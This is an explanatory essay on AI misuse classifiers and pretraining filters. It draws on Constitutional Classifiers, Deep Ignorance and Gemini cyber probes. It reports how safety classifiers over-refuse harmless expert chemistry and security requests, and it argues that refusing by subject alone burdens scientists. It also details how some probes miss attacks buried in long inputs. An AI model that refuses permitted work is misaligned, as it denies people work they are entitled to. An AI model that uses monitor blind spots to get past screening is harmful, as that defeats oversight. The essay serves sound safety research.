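A classifier that labels all biology dangerous is right 99% of the time with the web texts but only half the time with the biology texts, so training with the web texts does little to teach it any other distinction. Matched pairs, such as Wu and Wei's requests about banknotes and stage money, make the harmful and harmless examples even more similar.

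Harmless texts on the same subject are not enough by themselves, because users ask about everything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic covered the other cases. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content, and had a language model write requests and replies for each item. They then had models translate and paraphrase the results. For a classifier that blocks only help with chemical weapons, the list covers four groups:

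| | Chemistry | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Buying or purifying restricted chemicals (block) | Insider trading, running a Ponzi scheme (allow) |
| Harmless | Soap, batteries, high-school experiments (allow) | Making a sandwich, purification of natural gas (allow) |

The classifier allows the Ponzi scheme because it targets only one kind of misuse, and the language model's own training is supposed to handle other crimes. With all four groups in the data, neither chemistry nor criminal intent is enough to predict the label. Some harmless items also share vocabulary with forbidden ones. For instance, the allowed list includes "scaling up production of agriculture", which resembles the forbidden list's entry on scaling up production of restricted chemicals.

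Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless examples from the constitution to a general pool of harmless training texts improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. These examples help because the operator sets the threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. If a classifier confuses household chemistry with weapons, the operator has to raise the threshold, and the classifier then misses more attacks.

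They also removed the three allowed groups one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks the model's replies, but no group mattered most for both classifiers. This supports using varied harmless examples, but does not show that harmless chemistry is especially important. One possible reason is that Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Neither is mainly about chemistry, so confusion about chemistry would have had little effect on the results.

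Sharma and colleagues left "benign" examples produced by an automated attack generator out of the chemical-weapons classifiers, because many resembled the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable. They also found that classifiers worked better when built from a language model without safety training. Safety training may have taught the other models a broader idea of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is dangerous.

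### Removing dangerous texts from training data

Misuse classifiers can filter the text a language model is trained on, so that the model never acquires dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text.

The dangerous examples were 24,453 scientific papers related to WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The main harmless examples were 66,360 papers on general biology. Both sets come from the PubMed database, so they should differ little in format. However, the people who assembled the harmless set used keywords to exclude papers on the dangerous topics. The training data would therefore contain hardly any harmless discussion of those topics, and a classifier could learn to treat the topics themselves as dangerous.

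Since web pages rarely read like scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They did this three times for every dangerous paper but only for a sample of the harmless ones. In the training set, 71% of the rewritten texts are dangerous, compared with 21% of the originals (calculated from their counts). The classifier could therefore have learned the rewriting model's style as a source shortcut.

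O'Brien and colleagues also added to the training data about 75,000 web documents that contained suspicious terms, which a larger language model had labelled. It labelled 89% of them harmless, so the classifier was trained on many harmless texts with alarming vocabulary, written by many different people. This probably weakened both shortcuts.

The finished filter works in two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from the dangerous papers. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if dangerous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two sets of papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, among them "filoviruses" but also "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells".
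2. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a fine-tuned language model called ModernBERT scores it in chunks. The filter removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a test on held-out papers and their rewritten versions, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. These figures imply that it flagged 53% of the harmless texts. Precision inevitably fell, to 44%, when the test included the labelled web documents, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen those documents from the ones the list flagged. The labels on the web documents suggest that precision on ordinary web text is about 11%.

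The amount of text removed depends heavily on the second stage. In the table, "annealing" means a final phase of training on more carefully chosen text, including many scientific papers.

| Filter | Removed from main training data | Removed from annealing data |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Keyword list, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Keyword list, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

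The main training data contained about 410 million documents, so the keyword list alone removed about 34.5 million. If 89% of these were harmless, the filter discarded roughly 30 million harmless documents. This estimate is rough because it relies on a language model's labels, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data.

The researchers read some of the documents that the two-stage filter removed from the annealing data. These included a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Non-technical texts about Covid were a common kind of false positive. We would expect such errors if the classifier had learned to treat a topic as dangerous, but the examples don't prove that the keyword exclusion was the cause.

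### Why over-removal can be tolerable

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, with little measured loss in general performance. When they used the keyword list in both phases, the model's average score on four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. Its score on a version of WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Discarding an article about oil prices harms no particular user. The model can learn the same facts from other articles, and the developer can replace the discarded documents. But a missed document may teach the model something that is hard to remove later. These considerations favour a low threshold for discarding documents.

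However, the general tests are a poor measure of how much filtering hurts specialists. When O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genomics because these fields overlap with WMDP-Bio. One example question in WMDP-Bio asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapy researcher would want a correct answer, but the evaluation counts a wrong answer from the filtered model as a success.

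A company that controls access to its model can reduce this cost. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies give trusted users a model connected to a database of the removed knowledge.

Anthropic tried a similar filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a language model write some. The model answered general chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. Both classes are about science, so a classifier could not score well by recognising the subject, but it could use the difficulty of the question or the style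 of the model that answered it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions classified these documents best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check after the smaller model. The combined filter gave worse results than the smaller model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones used in the test. If so, the test had the same weakness as cross-validation on familiar datasets.

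With the smaller model as the filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, accuracy above chance fell by a third. Scores on harmless science did not fall significantly at that threshold, but they fell the most when the filter was too aggressive. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched the content they meant to remove. They report F1 but neither precision nor recall, so it is unclear how much harmless science the filter removed.

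Other companies disclose even less. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model (Fortune, 2025), but Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### Screening conversations

When a classifier screens conversations, each false positive interrupts a user with a harmless request. The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Sharma and colleagues had lengthened the list of allowed content, but had also changed the thresholds, the amount of training data and the range of forbidden content,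 so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), the successor to that paper, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system, measured on a month of real traffic with the classifiers running in the background. Comparing this with 0.38% overstates the progress, because a system of the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer paper's own comparison. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed far more computation.

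These averages cover all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology. The chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues had much higher false-positive rates on scientific text:

| Texts | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
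| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test for experts | 26.05% |

The first two figures exclude the language model's own refusals, which were another 3.6% of the WildChat conversations. The classifiers blocked conversations about chemistry about nine times as often as general traffic, and they blocked a quarter of the expert questions.

Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers did not understand advanced chemistry well enough. Larger classifiers had fewer false positives at the same level of protection, which supports this explanation. The training data may also have contributed. The allowed list mentions a few technical topics, such as spectroscopy and nanomaterials, but much of it concerns everyday products and school-level science. A classifier trained on it could learn to associate difficult chemistry with harm. Adding harmless expert-level examples would test this, and in early experiments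 false positives did fall when Sharma and colleagues added topics that a previous version had wrongly blocked.

A system can have a low overall flag rate and still flag one profession often. If 1% of conversations come from working scientists, and a system flags 0.05% of all conversations, all of them from scientists, it interrupts 5% of the scientists' conversations. The real figure is probably lower, since some flags will be correct and others will fall on other users, but the overall rate alone cannot rule out 5%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their fine-tuned classifiers did, even with thresholds set so that all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

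### Security work

Separating a request's subject from its danger is even harder in cybersecurity, because defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks. Security experts collected and labelled the short ones, such as requests to explain how a well-known data breach happened or to check code for weaknesses.

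To choose between probes, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted average of error rates:

error = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of text and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security prompts. Wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as wrongly flagging 25% of harmless security prompts. They consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security prompt occasionally. They also chose the thresholds on a set of ordinary prompts and attacks that contained no hard negatives, so security workers' requests did not influence the thresholds.

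The next table compares the probe they selected for further work with two Gemini models that received written instructions to detect attacks.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
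| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The probe flagged harmless security prompts nearly ten times as often as ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks and flagged twice as many harmless security prompts, so replacing the probe with a full language model would not solve the problem. Judging from the percentages, the tests appear to have contained only about 150 harmless security prompts and 60 conversations, so small differences between classifiers are unreliable.

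At a false-positive rate of 6.7%, a security professional who sends 20 such prompts in a day has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

### Longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues also tested how probes handle a change in the form of the input when the subject stays the same. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that included entire codebases, of which the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results depended mainly on how a probe combined its scores for individual tokens.

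| How the probe combines token scores | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Average weighted by learned importance, with long training prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |

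A simple average of token scores fails because a short harmful request barely changes it in a long text. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is −0.999. Using only the highest scores can cause false alarms, since a few of the many harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. The selected probe avoids both problems by detecting short passages that score high throughout.

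Even without a source shortcut, a probe could recognise an attack in a short prompt but miss it in a long one because of how it adds up the evidence. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### When the subject is a good enough proxy

A text's subject works best as a first filter for choosing which texts to examine more closely. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a system whose first stage only determines whether content is related to biology. A slower and more accurate classifier then examines the content that is. The first stage should miss few dangerous texts, because nearly all of them are about biology. It is also easier to build than a classifier that detects danger, because the same common words recur in every kind of biology text.

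False positives at this stage use extra computing time but do not block anyone. Anthropic's system also has two stages, but its first stage screens for attacks rather than for a topic. That stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

A request's subject is less useful for first-stage filtering in cybersecurity. A first stage that passed on everything about computer code would send the second stage a large share of all language model use and leave it most of the classification. A narrower filter for security topics would save more computing, but Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests also resemble ordinary coding requests, so a narrow filter could miss some of them.

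Refusing a request solely because of its subject is hard to defend while harm is rare, because the burden falls almost entirely on people who work in the field, including those who develop vaccines or repair vulnerable software. It is easier to defend when a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe and no better classifier exists, but then the effect on those people should be measured separately, as it was in the tests on expert chemistry and harmless security prompts.

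Operators can reduce that burden by using information from outside the text. If a company has verified that an account belongs to a virology laboratory, it can apply a higher threshold to that account, just as a platform can use a reliable record of where a post appeared. Verification creates its own burdens, which fall most heavily on students, independent researchers and people at institutions the company does not know.
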